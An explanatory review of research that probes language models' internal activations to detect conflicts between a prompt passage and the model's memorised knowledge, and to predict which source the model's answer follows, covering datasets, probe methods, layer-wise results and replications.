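# How language models internally register conflicts between a passage and their own memory

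## Background: passages, memory and reading a model's activations

A large language model can answer a factual question from its memory or from its context. Its memory, also called parametric knowledge, is whatever it can produce from its trained weights alone. Its context is the text in its prompt, which in many products includes passages that a search system has fetched for the question. The two usually agree. When a passage supports a different answer from the one the model gives without it, researchers call this a context-memory conflict. The model may follow either source, often without mentioning that they disagree. Some research looks for traces of these conflicts in the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. Most of that work uses small open-weight models and short factual questions.

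*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, uses the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" With no passage in the prompt, a model that has learned the usual history answers Germany, which is its closed-book answer. Now put a passage ahead of the question, with one word changed: "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917". The model can follow the passage and answer Taiwan, or follow its memory and answer Germany, as the question-answering model in the paper's illustration did. Longpre and colleagues found that such swaps often led their models to a third answer, usually a wrong one. An assistant could also point out the contradiction (disclosure) or decline to pick a side (abstention). Most experiments, though, score the choice between the passage's answer and the remembered one.

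### How researchers build a conflict

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) write each test item as $(q, e_M, e_C, a_M, a_C)$, where the subscript $M$ stands for memory and $C$ for context.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $q$ | the question | Who did the US fight in World War I? |
| $a_M$ | the memory answer, which the model gives closed-book | Germany |
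| $e_M$ | evidence that supports the memory answer | the original sentence, with Germany |
| $a_C$ | the answer that the conflicting passage supports | Taiwan |
| $e_C$ | the conflicting evidence | the edited sentence, with Taiwan |

The easiest way to get $e_C$ is an entity swap. Longpre and colleagues ran name-recognition software over Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, and kept the questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or location. For each question, they drew another answer of the same type at random from the same dataset and substituted it wherever the original answer appeared in the passage. The resulting dataset, NQ-Swap, has about 4,000 items according to *AdaCAD* (2024), a paper on generating text under conflict. Matching the type keeps phrases sensible, giving "declared war on Taiwan" rather than "declared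 war on September". Even so, when Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind by hand, they found 84% of the swapped passages fluent, against 98% of the originals.

A swap also leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence in which London replaces Washington D.C. as the capital of the USA, but the mention of the Washington Monument remains. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C., and it is hard to tell whether it ignored the passage or reasonably used the remaining clues.

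Xie and colleagues build their own dataset, which later papers call ConflictQA, starting from the model's memory. They ask the model $q$ closed-book and have it write a background passage, $e_M$, that supports its answer. They discard questions the model answers with "Unknown". For questions about entities they choose a rival answer of the same type, and for true-or-false questions they flip the answer. ChatGPT then writes a new passage, $e_C$, that supports the rival answer. They use a separate model, which judges whether one text implies another, to confirm that each passage supports its answer. They also show the original model $e_M$, ask the question again, and drop the item if the answer changes.

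The second check matters because a model can change its answer even when the only evidence in the prompt is text it has just written to support that answer. On the entity questions, this happened for 2.3% to 16.6% of answers, depending on the model.

Xie and colleagues also keep items on which the model's memory is wrong, because wrong answers come from the weights just as right ones do. For example, one model answered that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, while the conflicting passage had the correct name, Otto Preminger. Here the passage is right, unlike in the Taiwan example, so a conflict by itself doesn't show which side is right.

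### The limits of the closed-book test

All of this depends on $a_M$, which Zhao, Du and colleagues obtain by showing the model three worked examples to fix the answer format, asking $q$ with no passage, and taking the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding). This gives one answer to one wording of the question, and it can mislead in several ways.

An entity swap makes a true sentence false whether or not the model ever learned the fact, so the model may have no memory to contradict. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models with one-line conflicts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the same fact. The smaller models hardly ever answered from memory when asked who wrote a book. But several of them could not name any of the writers in the set even without the conflicting line, so they followed the prompt because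 they did not know the answer.

A single generated answer can also miss knowledge stored in the weights. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three open-weight models and trained a classifier on the models' internal states to rank the candidates. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in the 1,000 attempts. Their measure of how much a model knows was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, when computed from internal states than from the model's output probabilities. The gap varied widely by model (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama), and the questions covered only four relations, such as spouse and record label. In the running example, a model might therefore answer "Austria" closed-book and still encode "Germany" internally. An experimenter would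 then label the original, unedited passage as the conflicting one.

The alternatives to a closed-book answer don't agree with each other either. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for deciding whether a model has the knowledge to answer. One pair of methods, applied to Mistral-7B, gave the same result on 54% of questions in one multiple-choice dataset and on 7% in another. Shuffling the answer options, which doesn't change a question's meaning, could reduce a method's agreement with its results for the original order to around 40%.

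Changing the wording of a question is a more practical test. If a model answers a question correctly but fails on a paraphrase, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats the failure as a sign that the model does not hold the fact stably. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) build a filter on the same idea in *Task Matters*. They start from questions with at least two defensible answers and ask the model, in several wordings, whether each answer is correct. They keep a question only if the model accepts one answer and rejects its rival under every wording. They require the rejection because models tend to agree with whatever a yes/no question proposes, so a "yes" to Germany is weak evidence of what the model believes if it would also have said "yes" to Austria. Sun and colleagues say that the filter reduces this problem but does not remove it, and they treat the remaining questions as a conservative lower bound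 on what the model believes.

Of about 13,700 questions, 6,217 passed this filter for Qwen2.5-7B and only 177 for OLMo2-7B, a model of similar size. Comparing the two models therefore also means comparing different sets of questions, each limited to those on which the model was firmest. A model can still change its answer to a question that passed the filter when the format changes. When Sun and colleagues turned the surviving questions into multiple choice and told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge, it picked its previously confirmed answer 89.2% of the time, even with a supporting passage in the prompt.

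### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block (MLP), and each block reads the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for position $i$ at layer $l$ in its plainest form, which in slightly different notation is

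$$h_i^{\,l} = h_i^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{attn}_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{mlp}_i^{\,l}.$$

If a two-number stream is $(1, 0)$, and attention adds $(0.5, -1)$ and the MLP adds $(0, 2)$, the next layer receives $(1.5, 1)$. The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling that most current models apply to the input of each block. Below, an activation is the vector at one position and one layer.

An attention block at position $i$ reads the streams at that position and all earlier ones, while an MLP reads only the stream at its own position. In the example, the token "Taiwan" appears early in the prompt, and only attention can move information about it to later positions.

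Those later positions matter because the model predicts the first token of its answer from a single vector, the one at the last position of the prompt in the final layer. It normalises this vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per token in the vocabulary, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Anything the passage and the memory contribute to the choice between "Taiwan" and "Germany" must therefore reach the last prompt position by the final layer, which is why Zhao, Du and colleagues read the activations there.

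That choice has two limitations. A signal missing from the last position at layer 5 may be present at another position, from which a later attention block could move it. The first token also distinguishes the candidate answers only when they begin with different tokens, and "New York" and "New Delhi" may both begin with "New".

### Linear probes and how to score them

To find out whether an activation carries a given piece of information, researchers train a small classifier on it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its weaknesses. The model itself stays fixed and only the classifier learns. For a linear probe the classifier is logistic regression: it multiplies each entry of the activation $x$ by a learned weight, adds up the products, and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

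$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(x \cdot w), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In a toy example, an activation has three entries and training has produced the weights $w = (0.8,\ 0.5,\ -0.4)$. The Taiwan passage gives $x = (2,\ -1,\ 0.5)$ at the last position. The weighted sum is $1.6 - 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.9$, and $\sigma(0.9) \approx 0.71$, so the probe's estimated probability of a conflict is about 71%. The original passage gives $x = (-0.5,\ 1,\ 1.5)$, so the sum is $-0.4 + 0.5 - 0.6 = -0.5$ and the estimated probability is about 38%. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

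What a probe detects depends on its training labels. A conflict probe is trained on prompts with $e_C$ (label 1) and prompts with $e_M$ (label 0) to detect whether the passage contradicts the memory. A source probe is trained only on prompts with $e_C$, and its label records whether the model answered $a_C$ or $a_M$. Zhao, Du and colleagues train a separate probe of each kind for each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. They keep training questions out of the test set because a probe trained on the World War I item could score well on it from features of the question alone.

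Researchers keep probes this simple because a large classifier can learn the task by itself, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes. A good score would then reflect the classifier more than the activations. Even a simple probe can be misleading, so later experiments add controls.

Papers mostly report two scores. Accuracy is the share of cases the probe classifies correctly at a given cut-off, usually 0.5. AUROC, which needs no cut-off, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose three conflicting prompts score 0.71, 0.62 and 0.45, and three agreeing ones score 0.55, 0.38 and 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe misclassifies the conflicting prompt at 0.45 and the agreeing prompt at 0.55, so its accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. Of the nine pairs of one conflicting and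 one agreeing prompt, only the pair scoring 0.45 and 0.55 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

Accuracy and AUROC can differ greatly when conflicts are rare. If 95% of passages agree with the model's memory, a classifier that never reports a conflict is 95% accurate and has an AUROC of 0.5. Experiments often avoid this problem by using equal numbers of $e_C$ and $e_M$ prompts. A deployed system would not receive such a balanced mix, and it could raise many false alarms even with a high AUROC.

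### Encoded, used, reportable

Even if a conflict probe does well on the Taiwan passage and thousands like it, saying that "the model noticed the contradiction" combines claims that need separate evidence.

A language model encodes a conflict between a passage and the model's memory if a simple classifier, called a probe, can use the model's activations to tell conflicting passages from agreeing ones on questions the probe wasn't trained on. Probe scores are direct evidence of this, provided the probe detects the conflict itself and not something correlated with it, such as awkward wording in a sentence that was edited to create the conflict.

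A probe score cannot show whether the model uses the information, because that is a causal question. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream can therefore carry a trace of the conflict that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses the information, an experimenter has to change the activations in the middle of a run, either by adding a vector, which is called steering, or by removing one, and see whether the answer changes from Taiwan to Germany.

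A conflict is reportable if the model can put it into words, for example by telling the user that the passage has the wrong country. The evidence is the model's own text, which depends heavily on the prompt. A model may volunteer the contradiction, mention it only when asked, or deny it. If it answers "yes" when asked whether the passage contradicts what it learned, that is weak evidence, because it may also answer "yes" for the harmless original. Sun and colleagues had to filter out this same tendency to agree. A model that doesn't mention a conflict may still have the information. Similarly, in plain factual recall, Gekhman and colleagues' classifier ranked first some answers that the models never produced in 1,000 attempts.

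## Detecting that a passage contradicts the model's memory

Testing whether a model encodes a conflict is easier than testing whether it uses or can report one, because the experimenter only has to read the activations. Zhao, Du and colleagues did this in a 2024 workshop paper, and later work has reused their method. Wang and colleagues (2023) had detected conflicts by prompting the model to write down what it knew and then check for inconsistencies sentence by sentence, which took several more rounds of generation. Zhao, Du and colleagues wanted a test that used only the numbers a model computes anyway while reading the prompt. They hoped this would let an assistant alert its user to the conflict and leave the decision to them.

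### The probe, step by step

They use each question twice, once with the supporting passage (Germany) and once with the conflicting one (Taiwan). This gives two groups of prompts:

$$D^{e_M} = \{(q, e_M)\}, \qquad D^{e_C} = \{(q, e_C)\}.$$

The same three worked examples go into every prompt.

The conflict probe's label depends only on which group a prompt belongs to, so every prompt with a conflicting passage is labelled a conflict, whatever the model answers. Models often give neither the passage's answer nor the one from memory. In a follow-up paper, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025) ran Llama2-7B on NQ-Swap's conflicting passages without any intervention. It gave the passage's answer about 42% of the time and the memory answer about 22%. They scored by exact match, so some of the remaining third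 may be one of the two answers in different words.

Next, they run the model on the prompt and record its activations at the last token, before it writes any of its answer. At each layer they keep three vectors: the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP, and the hidden state, which is the residual stream after adding both outputs. Llama3-8B, the model in the main experiment, has 32 layers, so each prompt yields 96 vectors of 4,096 entries each.

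Each of these 96 places gets its own logistic regression, with one weight for each of the 4,096 entries. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y = y_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1, \qquad \lambda = 3 \times 10^{-4},$$

where $y_i$ is the true label and $\lVert W \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The first term grows as the probe gives the true label a lower probability, and the second grows with the size of the weights. Suppose a probe has only three weights, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4, and gives a conflicting prompt a 71% probability of conflict. The first term is $-\ln 0.71 \approx 0.34$ and the second is $0.0003 \times 1.7 \approx 0.0005$. The penalty is tiny here, but over thousands of weights it discourages the probe from relying on entries that match the training labels by chance.

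Zhao, Du and colleagues repeat the training 20 times with different random seeds and report the average score on the test questions. Besides accuracy and AUROC, they report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain a conflict, and recall is the share of conflicting prompts that the probe flags. AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall. With equal numbers of conflicting and agreeing prompts, guessing gives an AUPRC of about 0.5.

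### The layer curve in Llama3-8B

In the first layers, Zhao, Du and colleagues' probes classified held-out prompts no better than chance. Performance began to rise around layer 8, peaked at layers 13 and 14, and then declined slightly through the last layer. The best probes reached 90% accuracy.

AUROC and AUPRC climbed from the first layer onwards, while accuracy stayed at chance for several layers. Zhao, Du and colleagues conclude that the early layers contain no information about the conflict. The AUROC curve is also consistent with early probes that rank prompts slightly better than chance but have the cut-off in the wrong place. For example, suppose a probe scores two conflicting prompts at 0.45 and 0.40 and two agreeing prompts at 0.42 and 0.30. All four scores are below 0.5, so the probe labels every prompt as agreeing and gets two of four right. But it scores the conflicting prompt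 higher in three of the four pairs of one conflicting and one agreeing prompt, so its AUROC is 0.75.

Probe scores on the attention and MLP outputs followed the same upward trend as those on the hidden state up to layer 14. After that, they were clearly lower than the hidden-state scores.

A probe may detect a conflict from a layer's hidden state but not from its attention output, because earlier additions normally stay in the residual stream. The hidden state at layer 25 can still include what layer 13 wrote, while a block's output at layer 25 contains only what that block adds. Suppose layer 13 adds 2 units along the probe's direction when the passage conflicts with the model's memory and nothing when it agrees, and the attention block at layer 25 adds 0.1 in both cases. Along that direction, the hidden state at layer 25 is then 2.1 when there is a conflict and 0.1 when there isn't. The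 attention output is 0.1 either way, so a probe on it can't distinguish the two cases.

Zhao, Du and colleagues infer from the gap that the later attention and MLP blocks may not provide any further information about the conflict. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues drop the "may" in the follow-up paper. The cautious version fits the evidence better, because a lower score can still be above chance, and a later block could still add information about the conflict at another token position or in a form that a linear probe misses.

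The result supports the claim that, by the middle layers, the vector at the last position contains enough information for a weighted sum to separate most conflicting passages from supporting ones. This is narrower than their conclusion that language models have "internal mechanisms for identifying conflicts". The experiment has no control for side effects of the swap, such as awkward wording, so it can't establish that the model represents the contradiction itself.

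### Why the signal would appear in the middle layers

A model can detect a conflict only after it has computed both the passage's claim and the answer from its own memory. The follow-up paper's prompts end in a colon, and before the first layer, the vector at that position encodes only the colon. That vector is identical for the Germany and Taiwan prompts, so no probe on it could tell them apart.

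The first attention block can bring in information from earlier tokens, but the representations of those tokens still encode little more than the individual words. A probe on the first layer might detect that "Taiwan" appears in the prompt, which would help very little because the substitute names in NQ-Swap are also answers to other questions. A name that is wrong in one passage can therefore be right in another. The probe is also tested on questions that were not in its training data.

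To detect the contradiction, the model has to connect "Taiwan" with "declared war on" and "the United States", which are spread over several tokens. It also has to work out which fact the question asks for and recall "Germany" from its weights. The passage's claim and the recalled answer then have to reach the same position, where a later block can compare them. A block can read only what earlier blocks have written, so these steps take several layers, and one would expect the signal to be weak at layer 4 and strong at layer 14.

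This account is plausible, but neither paper tests it directly. One test would compare facts the model knows with facts it has never learned. If recall is necessary, the mid-layer signal should disappear for the unknown facts, even though the swapped passages look the same.

The probes also read only the last position. The result is easiest to read there at layer 14, but the model may have computed it earlier, at another position. When the model reaches "Taiwan" in the passage, it has already processed "The United States declared war on", so it could compare the name with its own prediction at that token. A later attention block could then copy the outcome to the end of the prompt, and the curve at the last token would look much the same.

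The decline after the peak has no tested explanation either. Perhaps the last layers mostly prepare the next token, and the fact that the sources disagree is less useful for that than the choice between "Taiwan" and "Germany".

### Other models and datasets

Zhao, Du and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama2-7B, an older model of similar size, with three datasets: NQ-Swap again; Macnoise, which Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced in work on making retrieval-based models more robust to counterfactual text; and ConflictQA, which Xie and colleagues built from models' own answers. On all three, the signal peaked around layers 13 and 14 and then gradually weakened, as in Llama3-8B. Zhao, Du and colleagues compare the shapes of these curves but give no peak scores in the text, so the agreement is more about where the signal appears than how strong it is.

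The pattern held across datasets, even though the model's behaviour differed. In the follow-up paper, Llama2-7B gave the passage's answer about 62% of the time on Macnoise and 42% on NQ-Swap.

ConflictQA is a useful addition because its conflicting passages are whole new texts, so the probe can't rely on clues left by a one-word swap. But the tested model wrote the supporting passages and ChatGPT wrote the conflicting ones, so a probe could get part of its score by detecting which model wrote the passage.

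In the follow-up paper, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues probed Llama2-7B and Google's Gemma2-9B on NQ-Swap, using the same penalty, the same 20 random seeds and the same rule against overlapping questions. In both models, AUROC rose from the first layer to the middle layers and fell in the later ones, especially for the attention and MLP outputs. The paper again shows the scores only as curves.

They don't name a peak layer for Gemma2-9B, but there is indirect evidence that it comes later than in the Llama models. They report that editing activations changed the model's choice of source most effectively in the layers where they could best detect conflicts. For their main editing experiments, they chose layers 12 to 15 of 32 in Llama2-7B, and layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 of 42 in Gemma2-9B, so "middle layers" describes the Gemma2-9B range only loosely.

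### Independent repeats

Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, reran the original experiment on Llama-3-8B with NQ-Swap. They also found the signal at layer 13, but with an accuracy of about 80%, compared with 90% in the original. They quote the original accuracy as about 85%.

The repeat does not explain why its result differs from the original's. The two papers report different weight penalties (0.0006 in the repeat and 0.0003 in the original), which could matter a little. The choice of questions could matter more. The repeat lists 4,746 conflicting and 4,746 non-conflicting prompts, which is all of NQ-Swap by its own count. If this includes questions that Llama-3-8B can't answer without a passage, some of the "conflicts" contradict nothing in the model's memory. If that were true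 of 20% of the prompts and the probe could only guess on them, a probe with 90% accuracy on the rest would score $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$ overall.

Laraspata and colleagues also tested whether the probes respond to false statements more generally. They gave Llama-3-8B a question together with an answer written by another model, reasoning that a made-up answer should clash with Llama's memory, much as the Taiwan passage does. They then applied the NQ-Swap probes to the activations from these prompts without retraining. AUROC stayed close to 0.5, and accuracy dropped in layers 15 to 25, where they had reported that the probes detected conflicts well. In the reverse test, a probe trained on the hallucinations of another model, Falcon-7B, was right on only 52% of NQ-Swap prompts when it used the model's output scores.

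The probe may have failed because the test data included long dialogues and questions from finance and medicine, where an 8-billion-parameter model may have no memory to contradict. The prompt format may also have contributed, since the test prompts had an answer after the question where the training data had a passage. In either case, the probe could detect name swaps in encyclopedia text but was not a general detector of false statements in a prompt.

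Yen (2026) reports a second replication in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, which mainly investigates whether a model that breaks a text into separate claims replaces some of them with what it remembers. Yen first trained conflict probes on 852 NQ-Swap activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, again at the last prompt token. Accuracy on held-out examples was 56% at layer 8, 88% at layer 20 and 82% at layer 28. Yen kept both versions of each question on the same side of the train-test split, and found that careless train-test splits gave badly misleading accuracies.

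Like the Llama curve, the Qwen curve starts close to chance in the early layers, rises clearly, then falls modestly. But its accuracy peaks about 70% of the way through the network, compared with about 44% in Llama3-8B. The drop at the end is hard to interpret because the software Yen used stores the last layer's vector after a final rescaling that the other layers' vectors don't receive.

| Study | Model | Data | Strongest signal | Accuracy there |
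| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao, Du and colleagues | Llama3-8B | NQ-Swap | layers 13–14 of 32 | 90% |
| Zhao, Du and colleagues | Llama2-7B | NQ-Swap, Macnoise, ConflictQA | around layers 13–14 of 32 | curves only |
| Zhao, Devoto and colleagues | Gemma2-9B | NQ-Swap | "middle layers" of 42 | curves only (AUROC) |
| Laraspata and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap | layer 13 of 32 | about 80% |
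| Yen | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | NQ-Swap | layer 20 of 28 | 88% |

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) also reports that statements that agree with a model's knowledge and statements that conflict with it form two separable clusters in the hidden states. Its probe was trained on MQuAKE, a knowledge-editing dataset that pairs each fact with its edited version.

### What is missing for newer and larger models

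Every model in the table dates from 2023 or 2024 and has between seven and nine billion parameters. No one appears to have published this kind of curve, for conflicts between text passages and memory, on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The two repeats are recent but use older models. The central measurement is two years old and relies mostly on one dataset of swapped names.

Research on related problems is slightly more advanced. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) uses the linear separability of hidden states to find where conflicts first become detectable, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reports the same trends in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. But it studies conflicts between pieces of text in the prompt, which a model could detect without recalling anything. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) trains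 probes on models that also take images, to distinguish three kinds of conflict from prompts with none.

Even new work on context-memory conflict uses models of similar size. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), a study of how to steer models towards one source, covers four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Only one of them, Qwen3-8B, is from 2025, and the main test sets are still NQ-Swap and Macnoise. Researchers use small models partly because a probe needs the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their largest models generally don't provide. A much larger model has more facts in memory and more layers in which to compare them with a passage, so its signal could be stronger or appear at a different depth, but we can't tell which from the small-model results.

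*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) reports detecting knowledge conflicts with up to 80.65% accuracy in Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters, but its labels record whether the model's response followed the prompt or its memory. This makes it a source probe rather than a replication of conflict detection. The conflicts include false statements about capital cities and, for programming tasks, a notice that a function the model would normally use is out of date. When the training and test data came from the same kind of task, accuracy tended to improve with depth and was highest in the later layers, with no peak in the middle. That would fit a model that registers a conflict first and settles on an answer later, although the study also used different data and read the activations at a different token.

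## Predicting whether the passage or the memory will win

Unlike a conflict probe, a source probe uses only prompts that contain a contradiction, and its label records whether the model's answer matches the passage or its memory. With the Taiwan passage, the label is "passage" if the model answers Taiwan and "memory" if it answers Germany. Zhao, Du and colleagues write these two groups as $D^{e_C}_{a_C}$ and $D^{e_C}_{a_M}$, where $e_C$ is the conflicting evidence in the prompt and the subscript is the model's answer.

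Awkward wording left by an entity swap can inflate a conflict probe's score, but it helps a source probe much less because every prompt contains a swap. A source probe can instead pick up anything that correlates with the model's choice between passage and memory, such as how famous the subject of the question is. The labels are also specific to one model, since Llama3-8B may follow a passage that Mistral-7B ignores.

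Researchers also drop prompts on which the model gives neither the passage's answer nor the memory answer. On NQ-Swap's conflicting passages, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues found that Llama3-8B gave the passage's answer 43% of the time and the memory answer 27%. The other 31% of its answers matched neither exactly, so a source probe's score does not cover them.

A source probe can show how early it becomes predictable whether the passage or the memory will win, and from which parts of the network. If the answer is one word, the outcome itself can be found without a probe, by letting the model finish and comparing its answer with the passage.

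### Why the classes need balancing

Models mostly follow the passage, so raw accuracy is as misleading here as it is when conflicts are rare. On Macnoise, Llama3-8B gave the passage's answer 69% of the time and the memory answer 19%. When other answers are excluded, always predicting "passage" is 79% accurate on Macnoise and 62% accurate on NQ-Swap.

The usual remedy for class imbalance is to discard passage-following prompts at random until the two classes are the same size. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2024) does this for both the training and test sets, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Another remedy is to report AUROC.

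Even when the whole set is balanced, memory wins more often on some topics than on others. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models and found that memory won, on average, 58% of conflicts about official languages but only 7% of those about company headquarters. A probe could therefore predict "memory" just by detecting that a question is about an official language, without any information about the particular conflict. Splitting the data by topic guards against this.

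Discarding prompts also makes the results noisy. Suppose a model follows the passage on 1,000 prompts and its memory on 100. Balancing keeps a random 100 of the 1,000, and two draws would share only about ten of those prompts. Tighidet and colleagues repeated their experiment with different draws and found that accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points in some cases. Their conclusions held for every draw, but with that much noise, a gap of a few points between two layers or two models means little.

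### One-sentence contradictions from ParaRel

Tighidet and colleagues start from ParaRel, a collection of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Nintendo, headquartered in, Kyoto). They first ask the model to complete each fact, with nothing in the prompt contradicting it. The prompt describes the type of answer they want and gives one example, because a model could complete "Napoleon passed away in" with a place or a year. Whatever the model answers counts as its memory, even when it is wrong. They remove facts whose subject gives the answer away, such as "Niger shares the border with Nigeria".

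Next, they choose a contradicting object. For a subject $s$, relation $r$ and remembered object $o$, they take every object $O_r$ that occurs with the same relation and rank them by the probability the model gives each one as the answer, from lowest to highest. They then keep

$$\{\bar{o} \in O_r : \bar{o} \neq o,\ \mathrm{rank}(\bar{o} \mid s, r) \leq k\}, \qquad k = 3,$$

which are the three objects the model finds least likely. This lowers the risk that the model had learned the "false" fact. It also makes many of the contradictions absurd, more so than the random swaps in NQ-Swap. One prompt begins "The Kingdom of Hungary had its capital as Connecticut."

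The full prompt is the false statement followed by the same sentence with the object missing. After "Harare is the capital city of Florida. Harare is the capital city of", Pythia-1.4B answered Zimbabwe, so the label is "memory". When a prompt of the same form stated that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is headquartered in Lyon, Llama3-8B answered Lyon, so the label is "passage". Tighidet and colleagues discard answers that match neither source. For example, Pythia-1.4B had answered that Craiova was in Europe, but when the prompt gave the continent as India, it answered Romania.

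ParaRel supplies 5,313 subject–relation pairs. Filtering out subjects that give away the answer leaves about 3,600. Combining each remaining pair with three objects produces about 10,000 prompts, and balancing reduces these to about 2,000.

Unlike Zhao, Du and colleagues, they don't probe the residual stream itself. They probe three sets of activations that feed into it: the attention output, the MLP output, and the wider inner layer from which the MLP computes its output. They read these at four positions in the prompt:

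| Position | In the Harare example |
| --- | --- |
| contradicting object | "Florida" in the first sentence |
| subject of the query | "Harare" in the second sentence |
| relation of the query | the final "of" |
| first token (control) | the start of the first "Harare" |

When a name takes up several tokens, the last one is used. The query ends with its relation, so the relation token is also the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer.

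They sort the relations into eight groups, such as geography, religion and media, then train the probe on seven and test it on the eighth. They also keep similar subjects and objects from appearing in both sets. The test is demanding because the probe has to generalize from, say, company owners to official religions. However, geography has 2,815 examples and the naming group has six, so the average, weighted by group size, mostly reflects the large groups.

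The experiment tested probes on Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The best score was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B at layer 15 on the relation token. The relation token was the most informative position overall, and MLP activations predicted the source better than attention outputs did. The probes also beat chance at the contradicting object, before the model reached the query.

At the first token, all four models stayed at about 50%. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's activations can't contain anything about Florida. The control therefore shows that the opening of the prompt doesn't predict the choice. It is weaker evidence about the subject as a whole, because the first token may be only part of a name, or "The" in the Centers for Disease Control prompt.

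That gap matters because the subject partly predicts the choice. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often each subject appears in The Pile, a large public training corpus, and found that subjects were more frequent when models answered from memory than when they followed the false statement. Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar pattern for countries in 17 of 31 models, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. A probe at "Harare" or the final "of" might partly measure how well the model knows Harare. Its predictions would still be right, but they would be based on a cause of the choice rather than the choice itself.

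### A second test, and a different kind of label

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, reran this probe on ParaRel with Mistral-7B and two newer models. They report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the two classes. The probe's score at each model's best layer was 0.75 for Mistral-7B, 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing between balanced classes would score about 0.5, so the probe found a signal in all three models, though a fairly weak one in Llama-3.1-8B.

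Brink and colleagues also object to the labels. When a prompt offers two answers that disagree, the label records how the model settled the disagreement as well as where it got its answer. To separate these, they build a dataset called AttriWiki in which only one source is available. They take a Wikipedia passage and test whether the model can recall a name in it. If it can, they delete the name from the passage so the model has to remember it. If it can't, they leave the name in so the model has to read it.

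Brink and colleagues trained a probe on these prompts and tested it on the ParaRel conflicts without retraining. It scored 0.81 for Mistral-7B, 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.79 for Qwen2.5-7B, higher than the rerun for all three models. They conclude that training without conflicts is better.

However, the two probes differ in more than their training data. Their probe combines all the layers, while the rerun uses the best single one. Their probe also reads the first generated token, while Tighidet and colleagues read the last token of the prompt. By the first generated token, the model has made its choice, or at least started on it. If it has just written "Taiwan", a probe can do well by detecting whether "Taiwan" appeared in the prompt.

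One of their tests suggests that this accounts for part of the score. They paired questions that the models could answer from memory with unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72, compared with 0.92 or higher on the ordinary question sets. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which probes for other properties, reads the last prompt token because the model has not yet generated any output that could contaminate the activations.

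The label Tighidet and colleagues use is the right one for predicting which source will win a conflict, because it records how the model resolves the disagreement. The AttriWiki result also shows that reading and remembering leave different traces in the model even when the two sources don't compete.

### Whole passages, and the shape of the activations

Zhao, Du and colleagues trained their source probes at the last prompt token, on NQ-Swap's longer passages. In Llama3-8B, performance improved gradually from the first layer to layer 16. For Llama2-7B on NQ-Swap and for both models on Macnoise, accuracy peaked at around layer 17. The conflict signal peaked earlier, at layers 13 and 14, so they infer that models detect a conflict before they choose a source. They plot the scores but don't give the peak values in the text.

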